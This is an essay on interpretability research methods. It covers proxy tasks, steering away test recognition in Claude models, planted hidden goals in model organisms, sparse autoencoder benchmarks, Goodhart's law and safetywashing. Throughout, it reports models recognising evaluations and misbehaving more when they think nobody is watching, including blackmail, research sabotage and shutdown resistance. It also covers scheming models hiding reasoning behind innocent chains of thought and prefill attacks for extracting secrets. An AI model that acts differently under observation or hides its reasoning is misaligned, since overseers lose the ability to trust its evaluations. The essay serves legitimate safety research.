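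There is good evidence that recognising tests made Sonnet 4.5 look somewhat better than it was, but poor evidence for exactly how much. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, similarly could not rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested (Fortune, 2025). But the model had also improved. Even at its worst under steering, it misbehaved less on the honeypots than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without steering (about 11%). On the research-sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time.

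### The same method on newer models

The North Star in this case concerned future models. Anthropic has since released several, so researchers can check how well success on Sonnet 4.5 predicted success on later models. Few proxy tasks in this field have been checked this way.

The results were weaker with Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Anthropic again found that steering made the model mention tests less and misbehave modestly more in its automated audits, which are long simulated conversations run by another model. This time, steering with random vectors had a similar though smaller effect, so part of the increase probably came from steering itself rather than the particular vectors used. In three tests where the model acts on its own, blackmail rose slightly in one and the other two showed no change. On tests of sycophancy and of cooperation in deceiving users, some vectors made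 the model behave better, but random vectors sometimes changed the scores by as much.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported steering an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with three vectors built from many pairs of prompts about being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The controls were vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Subtracting the test-related vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly in the form of help with harmful requests. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and the steered model still misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. In Claude Opus 4.7, steering with the same three vectors had a slightly larger effect on deception and on leaving out important information than in earlier models, though the effect was still modest.

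The problem persisted in Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did and, judging by its internal activity, seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but thought the trend worth watching.

Steering kept reducing mentions of tests and uncovering a little more misbehaviour, but that doesn't establish that the method still worked. We would expect a small increase in misbehaviour if the newer models are well behaved even when they believe a situation is real, or if steering no longer removes much of their recognition of tests. We also can't treat the results as a clean trend, because Anthropic changed the vectors, the strength of the steering and some of the scenarios between models.

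It is hard to check directly whether a model still recognises a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short English descriptions. The tool found signs of test recognition in 7.6% of the model's turns in the automated audits, and in most of those turns the model had not mentioned testing. It found such signs in seven of about 2,700 turns of the company's own coding work. A probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the tool. If most recognition goes unmentioned and the instruments for finding it disagree, a fall in mentions is weak evidence that recognition has fallen.

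### Looking for a goal that somebody planted

We have no independent record of how often Sonnet 4.5 or its successors would misbehave if they were sure that nobody was testing them, so we can't say whether 8% is above or below the true rate. With a model organism, the researchers who trained the model know which behavior they trained into it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study by Sam Marks and colleagues, tested whether people can discover a model's hidden goal. The researchers fine-tuned a model to have such a goal, and other researchers, acting as auditors, tried to find it. Their answers could then be checked against the real goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents the study as a proxy task that is fundamentally about understanding. Google DeepMind's team suggests that AI agents could also act as auditors, and it considers sparse autoencoders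 useful for extracting hidden goals. This makes sense because the auditors didn't know which concept to look for, so they couldn't start by building a probe for it.

The team also has a serious reservation about how some of the auditors succeeded. The dataset they received included some of the documents used to plant the goal, which were a small fraction of the data but obviously suspicious to anyone who came across them. Some of the successful solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search for suspicious passages. If a model develops a hidden goal by accident during ordinary training, there may be no documents that describe it, so the team found it "highly unclear" that such solutions would work on a real case. It still thought the study was great work that taught researchers something about how to identify hidden goals.

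The planted documents raise the chance of success even for methods that would be useless against a real schemer. In terms of Bayes' rule, this brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, so success is weaker evidence. The effect is mainly on methods that read the data. Success would be better evidence if auditors found the goal using only the model's internal activity or behaviour. A method that failed to find the goal even with access to the documents would look very unpromising for harder cases.

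Researchers have also built model organisms for test recognition. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project in which Hua and his colleagues trained several models to act differently when tested. Because they had trained in the difference themselves, they could see whether steering removed it. Anthropic later took some of the prompts for its steering vectors on Opus 4.5 from Hua's work, so a method developed on artificial cases was then tested on a real one.

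### Natural behaviour or model organisms

Google DeepMind's team generally prefers to study problems that have appeared on their own in real models. It does not count model organisms as robustly useful settings. Someone who explores a model organism without a definite question may spend months on quirks of its training that no future system will share. The team welcomes model organisms that have one specific property, but is less keen on attempts to build a general stand-in for a misaligned future model. It asks any project on a model organism for a more convincing North Star and proxy task than it asks of other projects.

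A commenter on the post argued the opposite, that a problem researchers have built to resemble what they expect in future systems may be a better guide to those systems than one that occurs naturally today. The commenter expected future systems to differ greatly from current ones. They would be very expensive to evaluate, would know a lot about their own situation, and might be scheming.

The commenter's example was the *prefill attack*, in which researchers write the beginning of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. This works well for getting secrets out of current models. The commenter suspected that it works because those models are not very clever and are not looking out for it, and expected more capable models to resist it. If so, an experiment on an ordinary current model would overstate how well the attack will work on future models. Researchers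 could instead tell a model organism about prefill attacks, either in its prompt or by fine-tuning it on invented documents that describe them, and see whether the attack still works. They might get the opposite result.

One of the post's authors replied that he was happy with model organisms for testing a very specific thing that researchers expect to see in future models, but doubted that researchers could explore one freely and expect to discover something useful. He also thought some features on the commenter's list do not require a model organism. Researchers can simulate the difficulty and expense of evaluation with current models, which already know a good deal about their situation. Scheming is harder to imitate, and he thought attempts to do so by prompting were less sound. He much preferred real models where they offer a good proxy, as Sonnet 4.5 did for test recognition, because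 they are more realistic.

The commenter largely agreed about exploration, but still thought that people developing *methods* should work more on model organisms than on today's ordinary problems, so the two disagreed about less than it first seemed. A planted behaviour is little help in finding out what models do, because its makers already know what they planted. But that knowledge lets them check whether a method finds everything it should, which they can't do as well with Sonnet 4.5. The commenter's case is strongest for attacks and detectors that a cleverer model could learn to evade, because an ordinary current model may not try to evade them.

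Some problems have no good proxy of either kind. For example, future models may reason in lists of numbers that people can't read, whereas today's models reason in text. Google DeepMind's team thinks detecting deception in such reasoning is extremely important, but is too unsure what those models will look like to study it productively now. Its usual advice in such cases is to wait until more capable models provide a better proxy. Another commenter thought a project could reasonably go ahead without a proxy if its researchers could explain why one is so hard to find and why they expect further work to be worthwhile anyway. The commenter acknowledged that this is a much higher standard because it relies on longer chains of argument, which are easier to get wrong and harder for other researchers to check.

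## When a better score is not progress

Researchers can improve their scores on a bad proxy for months without getting closer to their actual goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks it made this mistake in 2024 with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that break a model's internal activity into many components. Many other interpretability researchers were also working on SAEs.

Researchers hoped that a language model represents concepts as overlapping directions in its activations, and that an SAE could separate these directions to show which concepts were active at any moment. But nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses to check an SAE's components against, so researchers scored SAEs on two things they could compute, reconstruction and sparsity.

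An SAE turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *h*, which gives the strength of each component and consists mostly of zeros. It then uses *h* to build an approximation of the original activations, *x̂*. Reconstruction is better the closer *x̂* is to *x*, and sparsity is better the fewer components are active at once. In the basic design, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁,

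where ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² is the squared reconstruction error, ‖*h*‖₁ is the sum of the component strengths, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises that sum. An SAE that uses more components can usually rebuild the activations better, so researchers counted a new design as an improvement if it had a lower error at the same sparsity.

They also put the rebuilt activations back into the language model and measured how much worse it became at predicting text. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the *loss recovered* as

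(*H** − *H*₀) / (*H*orig − *H*₀),

where *H*orig is the model's normal prediction error, *H** is its error with the rebuilt activations, and *H*₀ is its error when researchers set those activations to zero. If the three errors are 2, 2.4 and 10, the loss recovered is (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.95.

It is hard to say whether a reconstruction score of 0.95 is good, because the missing 5% might be a slight loss of fluency or might contain everything the model knows about deceiving people. Perfect reconstruction would be wonderful, but nobody expects it, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* questions what a lower but nonzero error means. The team felt that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that started much of this work, it had learnt little about whether SAEs would deliver what it hoped for.

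A worse SAE can even get a better score. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited size could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active component at a time. It would be a lookup table with a separate entry for every input, and it would explain nothing. A more common problem is *feature absorption*. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can learn "pig" and "mammal except pig" in place of "pig" and "mammal", and then only one component is active for a pig instead of two. This improves sparsity, but anyone who uses the second component to detect mammals will miss the pigs.

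### Giving sparse autoencoders a job

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same Google DeepMind team, reported a test of whether SAEs were useful for anything. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were eventually going to serve ambitious purposes. They chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful requests to a model, including requests disguised with a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get past the model's safeguards.

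An ordinary linear probe uses all of a model's activations at a given point, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a probe built on a few SAE components to use only the important concepts, and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including some jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The prompts also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as one asking the model only to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

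The prediction was wrong. The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE component could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 components fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

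The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations. This lowered AUC by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and about 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded information that the probes needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts, and an average reconstruction error does not show this.

Results on one task can't establish a technique's value, and the team came to doubt whether even a perfect SAE should have done best on this one, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, with subjects ranging from front-page headlines to grammatical errors. They concentrated on difficult conditions where SAEs might have an advantage, with little training data, few examples of one class, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data.

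Their main test simulates a practitioner who tries five ordinary probing methods, picks whichever does best on validation data, and uses it on the test data. The researchers then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the procedure. Under normal conditions, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference. Validation results predict test performance poorly when labels are wrong or the test data has shifted, so for those cases the researchers compared SAE probes with ordinary ones directly, and the SAE probes again did no better.

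This is a good study design because a project is worth only what it adds to existing methods. The study also tested whether two years of improvements in reconstruction had made SAEs more useful. Across eight SAE designs, the newer ones gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on detecting concepts and on steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four places in two small Gemma models, and another language model wrote examples of each concept. For steering, a language model gave each output three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any of them pulls it down sharply. The table gives the paper's averages.

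| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE component chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE component chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

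Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did badly at both detecting concepts and steering, and prompting beat every other method at steering. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE component raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. A researcher who used detection as a proxy for steering would have reported a large improvement when steering had not improved. A program that only counts words did nearly as well at detection as the better methods, which suggests that the test was fairly easy and that a high score is weak evidence that a method has found the concept.

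### The case for sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that some of the poor performance came from the automatically written labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead chose and labelled the components with their own supervised procedure, and SAEs then came close to LoRA on the same benchmark.

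This shows that the 2025 scores partly reflected the quality of the labels. But LoRA itself scored well below prompting in the original results, and the new procedure needs supervision, whereas much of the appeal of SAEs was that they didn't. The rebuttal makes SAEs look like a respectable steering method, though still not one that most people would try first.

The better argument for SAEs is that they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. Researchers studying why models invent facts came across SAE components that seemed to be active when the model recognised a person or thing. Steering with these components could make the model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also credits SAEs with helping researchers discover that models plan ahead. A probe could have confirmed either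 discovery, but only after somebody had thought to look for it.

An SAE helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their own data. One of the components that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, which worked because all the questions were in the harmless set. They corrected the data, which also helped the ordinary probes that went on to beat the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE component that disagreed with some labels in a well-known grammar dataset and was often right. On sentences with wrong labels, it did considerably better than an ordinary probe. However, the ordinary probe could also reveal that the labels were wrong, so an SAE was not essential for finding the errors.

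Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of SAE research without abandoning SAEs. It now considers them good for exploration, but thinks researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. The team could not have reached that conclusion from reconstruction scores alone.

### Better metrics with problems of their own

If reconstruction is a poor proxy, researchers can add other metrics. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics and found that gains on the usual proxies did not reliably lead to better practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of components, were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts.

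A year later, Chanin (2026), a co-author of the benchmark, audited six of its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. The first, spurious correlation removal, starts with a probe that has learnt to rely on gender when it should detect profession. The researcher deletes the SAE components most associated with gender and measures how much the probe's detection of profession improves. In the second, targeted probe perturbation, the researcher deletes the components for one concept and checks that only the probe for that concept becomes less accurate.

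With 500 components deleted, both scores fell as the SAEs received more training, so an untrained SAE would score higher than a trained one. With ten deleted, a more usual setting, scores on the gender test still fell with training for two of four SAEs. These flaws weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which had done well on both metrics, although they also led on three others. The general finding that better reconstruction can fail to make an SAE more useful doesn't depend on the two bad metrics.

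Chanin also scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed. On one version of targeted probe perturbation, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single comparison to separate them reliably. The best metric, which used the 113 datasets from the probing study, averaged 0.800 and required a difference of only 0.008. Even with that metric, variants of a single design were hard to tell apart.

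Reconstruction error was the steadiest metric, which helps explain why researchers relied on it for so long. It always shows a clear winner, whereas the measures closer to what they wanted are noisy and sometimes contradict one another. A team under pressure to show progress will naturally choose a metric that shows clear improvement.

Researchers can check SAEs directly on artificial data, because they decide what its true components are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true components in such data. Real language models may be easier or harder to decompose, but this is a poor result in a setting that should suit the method.

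### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

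*Regressional* Goodhart occurs even if everyone is honest and nothing strange happens. Suppose a team compares several lie detectors and picks the one with the best test score. Each score *S* is the detector's true value *V* plus an error *E*, and the highest score probably belongs to a detector that is both good and lucky. If *V* and *E* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true value of a detector with score *s* is

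E[*V* | *S* = *s*] = *s* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*)).

The fraction is the covariance of *V* and *S* divided by the variance of *S*, which is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of *V* from *S*. If true values and errors have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A detector that scores 2 points above the mean then has an expected true value only 1 point above the mean, and the other half of the apparent gain is noise.

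Choosing by score still helps. With both variances equal to 1 and twenty detectors to choose from, the winner will on average score about 2.6 and have a true value of about 1.3. A team that could see the true values would pick a detector worth about 1.9 on average. Choosing by score therefore gets the team most of the available benefit, and the team goes wrong only if it takes 2.6 to be the winner's true value. Choosing by score helps less if errors are sometimes enormous and true values never are, because the very highest scores are then mostly error.

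*Extremal* Goodhart happens when a relationship holds in the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. SAEs of ordinary size are often easier to interpret when they have fewer active components. If researchers pursued sparsity and reconstruction without limit, they would end up with the giant lookup table.

A measure can also be an effect of what people care about, in which case changing the measure directly doesn't change the cause. This is *causal* Goodhart. For example, models that recognise a test often produce text saying so, and a developer could train a model never to mention tests. The model could still recognise tests and behave differently in them.

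In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with other aims exploits the measure. A scheming model might behave well in a safety test because passing gets it released. A company could also exploit a measure by advertising its models' safety using a benchmark on which any larger model would do better.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) called this last practice *safetywashing* in their paper of that name. They collected many language models' results on standard tests of abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, so the researchers could give each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the main pattern in many scores. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability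 ranking.

Scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgements. Other scores, such as measures of social bias and of harmful behaviour in text games, were not closely correlated with it. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe.

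When a safety score correlates strongly with capability, ordinary AI progress would probably have brought much of the same gain, so a safety team can't take credit for it. The property being measured can still be important, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect whatever caused the improvement. The team can test whether its method contributed by comparing models of equal capability, with and without the method. If the safety score is higher with the method, the project has added something.

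Models' ability to recognise tests has since made the problem worse. A more capable model may be better at recognising tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was, and can then score better on safety without being safer in real use.

### Trying to break the measure

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to *red-team* their own proxies, meaning to look for ways to score well without making progress. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". That detector could score highly on a benchmark full of admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

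Chanin's audit shows how to test metrics systematically. It applies them to SAEs whose quality is already known, including some with random weights and one that represents the artificial data perfectly. A metric that scores the random SAEs above better ones is broken. Repeating the measurement shows how much of a difference in scores is due to chance, but even a metric with little random error can measure the wrong thing. A safety team could similarly test its metric for lie detectors on a useless detector that responds only to the length of an answer.

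Retesting a detector on fresh data of the same kind will show whether its high score was luck, but not whether it relies on a quirk of wording that the fresh data shares. To catch that, the team has to test on a new distribution where the wording is different. Kantamneni and colleagues found a component that seemed to detect the phrase "living room", with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the text into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the component had learnt the English phrase.

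Comparing with simple methods is the most uncomfortable remedy for researchers, because it often removes a result they like. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes that used each component's highest value across the whole prompt slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and on 19.6% of them the SAE probes beat an ordinary probe that used only the last word. When they let the ordinary probe combine information from the whole prompt too, in a way that suited it better, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

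In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit that they kept being "tricked by promising results for SAEs", which disappeared when they looked hard for a better baseline. They had wanted SAEs to do well, and people who want a method to succeed tend to spend far more time on it than on the alternatives. The paper therefore recommends putting equal effort into both.

### Starting with the simplest method

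Google DeepMind's team turns this lesson into a rule for choosing methods, which it calls *method minimalism*. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering, and add complexity only when these fail. The team thinks that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are biased towards elaborate techniques because these are more satisfying. The team says the best way to suppress test recognition in Sonnet 4.5 was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, despite all the field's work on SAEs.

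The team's study of shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro followed this rule. Examining such a large model's internals would have taken a lot of resources, so the team first read its chain of thought and tried a clearer prompt, and stopped once the model complied. A team determined to use SAEs might have spent months looking for a "self-preservation" component, and could easily have mistaken a plausible one for the explanation.

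The clearer prompt was not enough for some of the Codex models that Palisade tested. If outsiders had access to those models' internals, method minimalism would call for more powerful tools.

Simple methods can also fail without anyone noticing. A scheming model might write an innocent reason in its chain of thought, and a researcher who stopped there would report no problem. The team says that all methods are flawed and that rigour comes mainly from trying to prove a hypothesis wrong. In the Gemini study, the researchers did this by changing the prompt. They would have had much less reason to stop investigating if they had only read the chain of thought.

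Under this rule, the team still welcomes new methods when the standard ones have failed on a well-chosen task and somebody has worked out why. It would accept even a very complicated method that verifiably did better. It also notes that what counts as simple depends on what a team already has. For example, an SAE takes a lot of compute to train but is easy to use if another team has already trained it.

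### Whether task scores push out understanding

One critic argued in 2026 that competing on task performance is a trap for interpretability researchers. They have to do the extra work of examining a model's internals, while their competitors only write prompts. The projects that survive will be those that improved the score, whether or not anybody learnt how the model works. Researchers may say they value both understanding and performance, but only performance is easy to measure, so it will gradually become their main goal.

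The critic's example was a type of tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in English. Such tools may help with monitoring, but nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activations that led to it, and they can describe thoughts that aren't there. In the critic's view, they fail as explanations and may eventually fail as safeguards too.

The approach does not require every project to outperform other methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* distinguishes projects that contribute a method from projects that contribute understanding. Researchers have to compare a new method with simpler ones, but they can test an explanation by checking a prediction based on it, as in the shutdown study. Similarly, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.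 Removing it would be a worthwhile test of the explanation even if a clever prompt could get the same harmful answers.

The history of SAEs also gives little support to the alternative. In 2024 researchers were pursuing understanding but ended up optimising a score anyway, reconstruction error. They learnt more about what SAEs do and don't capture from the failed probing tests than from the steady improvement in reconstruction. Smith and colleagues also reported separately that SAEs were outperformed as probes and that they were useful for finding faults in data. They would have had no reason to mention the second result if only the score had counted.

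The critic is right about the pressure to raise scores, though. A task score is easier to put in a paper or a grant report than an insight, and a funder who sees only the score will favour projects that raise it. Google DeepMind's team also thinks that most safety-relevant contributions from work on today's models are methods, because most facts about those models won't carry over to later ones. It values the discovery of the components for recognised people and things more for showing that SAEs can find the unexpected than for what it revealed about invented facts. A researcher who wants to understand today's models for their own sake will dislike this way of valuing the work, even if the tests are fair.

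## Revising goals and tasks while the theory of change stays fixed

When a team changes part of a project, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is fixing a flawed proxy task or keeping a favourite method alive. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives a rule for which parts may change. The rule applies to *focused projects*, in which researchers choose a proxy task at the start and use it to guide their decisions. In these projects, the theory of change "typically remains stable" and gives the researchers confidence that the work is worthwhile. They may refine the North Star as they go, and change the proxy task so that it tracks the North Star better.

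Researchers check the proxy task against the North Star, and the North Star against the theory of change. If the task no longer tracks the North Star, they adjust the task or pick another. A North Star is supposed to be a problem that stands in the way of the theory of change, so if researchers learn that solving it wouldn't help, they should look for a different one.

For example, the lie detector team's theory of change is that developers who catch a deceptive model can stop it from doing harm. Its North Star is to detect lies in future models, and its proxy task uses a dataset of lies told by a current chatbot. If the team finds that many of these "lies" are honest mistakes, it should replace the dataset. If it comes to believe that future models will mislead people mostly by choosing which true things to say, it should change its North Star, perhaps to detecting an intention to mislead.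 The theory of change stays the same in both cases.

Teams have good reason to revise their tasks before their theory of change. A few weeks of work can expose the quirks of the dataset and model that a proxy task depends on, but a team learns little from six months in a laboratory about how developers and future models will behave over years, which is what the theory of change depends on. A theory of change can therefore survive a project because nothing in the project could have counted against it, and in that case its survival is no evidence that it is true.

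### One task, many methods

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang kept the same theory of change and proxy task throughout their project on misleading cues that nobody can remove from the training data. Google DeepMind's team supervised them at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

They did change their methods and the exact dataset. Early on, they tried removing unwanted concepts from the *gradients*, the signals that determine how training adjusts a model's weights, but this and several other ideas didn't work. The method they settled on removes the concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning, so that the model can't rely on them as it learns. One use is to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.

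The researchers had therefore settled on the kind of test before they thought of the method that passed it, so it is harder to suspect them of designing the test to suit the method. The changes of dataset are a weakness, because a method can fail on three datasets and pass on a fourth by luck. Nanda and colleagues don't say how many datasets the pair tried, and call their account a stylised history, so the real project was presumably messier.

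### A task found afterwards

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, also at MATS, started without a proxy task. They ran an *exploratory project*, in which researchers follow their curiosity and look for a proxy task at the end to validate what they found. They wanted to know what a language model learns from being trained to reason at length before answering, so they compared a model trained this way, called a *thinking model*, with the *base model* it was made from.

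They went through the thinking model's reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed. Their measure was the KL divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)],

where *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the two models give to token *x*. It is zero when the models agree completely. The large differences were rare, and came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the thinking model writes "Wait" and goes back over its work. If the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model was decent at backtracking. They concluded that it might already know how to backtrack and other such moves, but not when.

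That idea led to an experiment, which became the proxy task. The base model writes the answer while the thinking model follows along. When the thinking model's activity indicates that a certain kind of reasoning step is due, the researchers add a steering vector for that step to the base model's activations. If the base model lacks only timing, this hybrid should do nearly as well as the thinking model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, scored it by the share of the gap it closed,

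(*A*hybrid − *A*base) / (*A*thinking − *A*base),

where *A* is accuracy. On MATH500, a set of competition-level maths problems, a base model called Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4%, the thinking model QwQ-32B scored 86.4%, and their hybrid scored 84.4%. The hybrid had closed 91% of the gap, with steering on only 12% of the tokens.

This was the best of ten results. A smaller Llama model closed 3.5% of the gap on the same problems. The controls also show that timing explains less of the gain than one might infer from the 91%. The hybrid included a general vector trained to capture what whole answers from the thinking model have in common, such as their style, and this vector alone raised accuracy to 76.8%. With the specific vectors added at random moments, accuracy was 77.8%, so correct timing accounted for 6.6 of the 21 points gained. In another comparison, the paper reports 59.4% for the same base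 model on the same benchmark, which is a reason to be careful with differences of a few points. The thinking model also helped choose the tokens, because the researchers tried several steering strengths at each step and kept whichever token had the highest probability under the thinking model.

The researchers later narrowed their claim. In the 2025 version, they had suggested that *distillation*, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, might also mainly teach it when to use skills it already has. The conference abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* covers nine thinking models: five trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and four trained by distillation. The hybrids recovered much more of the performance of the reinforcement learning models than of the distilled ones, and the researchers concluded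 that distillation changes the skills themselves.

The claim about models trained by reinforcement learning survived, and it now has broader support, since QwQ-32B was the only such model in the 2025 version. The earlier scores had not clearly shown a split between that model and the distilled ones. The hybrid with QwQ-32B did best on MATH500, but on a set of grade-school problems it closed only 57.9% of the gap, while a hybrid with a distilled model closed 81.8%.

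### Tentative goals

Google DeepMind's team also describes an approach between focused and exploratory research. Researchers pick a promising setting and a tentative proxy task, work on the task for a few days, then decide whether to keep it. The team often recommends this approach to people early in their careers. Its example is a search through the transcripts that Gemini 3 Pro produced during reinforcement learning.

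One tentative North Star was to discover strange behaviour in future models so that developers could fix it, and the matching task was to find strange behaviour in Gemini 3 Pro. Another was to learn whether reinforcement learning causes models to recognise tests, and its task was to look for signs of this in the transcripts. The team calls this second task a stepping stone, because the next step after a positive result is to ask whether training rewarded the behaviour, and why. The team found the work much less productive before it had a North Star in mind.

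Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a brief search, done partly by hand and partly with automated raters, as a proof of concept. In at least one example, the model suspected that a long conversation was a test of whether it remembered the first instruction. The model also expressed frustration in situations that seemed impossible or contradictory, and once wrote "My trust in reality is fading".

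These examples show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often. They don't show that training caused it, since, as Google notes, the transcripts also contain behaviour that training did not reinforce. Finding something strange was also a very easy task, because anyone who searches enough transcripts will find something odd. Success is therefore weak evidence that the method would find the behaviour that matters in a future model.

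### Five tries and one success

The freedom to change tasks has a drawback, and Bayes' rule shows how large it can be. In the earlier example, a team gave its method a 20% chance of helping with the North Star. The method had an 80% chance of passing the proxy task if it would help and a 40% chance if it wouldn't, so a pass raised the team's estimate to 33%.

Now suppose the team tries the method on five independent tasks of this kind and reports that it passed one, without mentioning the others. If the method helps, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 0.9997. If it doesn't, the chance is still 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.922. The likelihood ratio is 0.9997 / 0.922, or about 1.08, so the estimate should rise only from 20% to about 21%.

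| Tasks tried | Likelihood ratio of "it passed at least one" | Chance that the method helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 27% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 24% |
| 5 | 1.08 | 21% |
| 10 | 1.01 | 20% |

This can happen without anyone lying. A team may drop each failed task for a reason that sounds good at the time, such as a noisy dataset or a model that was too small, and forget the task by the time it writes the paper. Readers who see only one task and one success will make the calculation in the first row.

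If the team reports every result, the full record can count against the method despite the one success. One pass and four failures have a likelihood ratio of 2 × (1/3)⁴, about 0.025, which lowers the estimate from 20% to less than 1%. That estimate is too low if some of the dropped tasks really were bad, but readers can judge this only if they know about those tasks. Four passes and one failure would raise the estimate to 57%.

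Trying five *methods* on one fixed task is less risky. Suppose each method has its own 20% chance of helping, and luck affects each method's result independently. A method that passes then has a 33% chance of helping, however many others failed, because their failures are not evidence about it. This counts in favour of Casademunt and Juang's project, where most of the changes were to the method. Some risk remains, because five methods that share a flaw can all pass for the same bad reason, and the winner's exact score will still tend to overstate how good it is.

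### Keeping revisions honest

A team can avoid most of this by settling on the new task before seeing how the method does on it. The team writes down the task, the score that would count as success, and the reason for the change. The reason should make sense to someone who hasn't seen the method's results, such as "the dataset contains honest mistakes" rather than "the method didn't work on it". A revision that also helps competing methods, as Smith and colleagues' correction of their dataset did, is unlikely to be self-serving.

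A new test can also make up for evidence weakened by earlier tries. If the team from the example chooses a sixth independent task in advance and the method passes it, the likelihood ratio of 2 applies in full, and the estimate rises from 21% to 35%. If the method fails, the estimate drops to about 8%. The sixth task has to be one the method could fail for new reasons.

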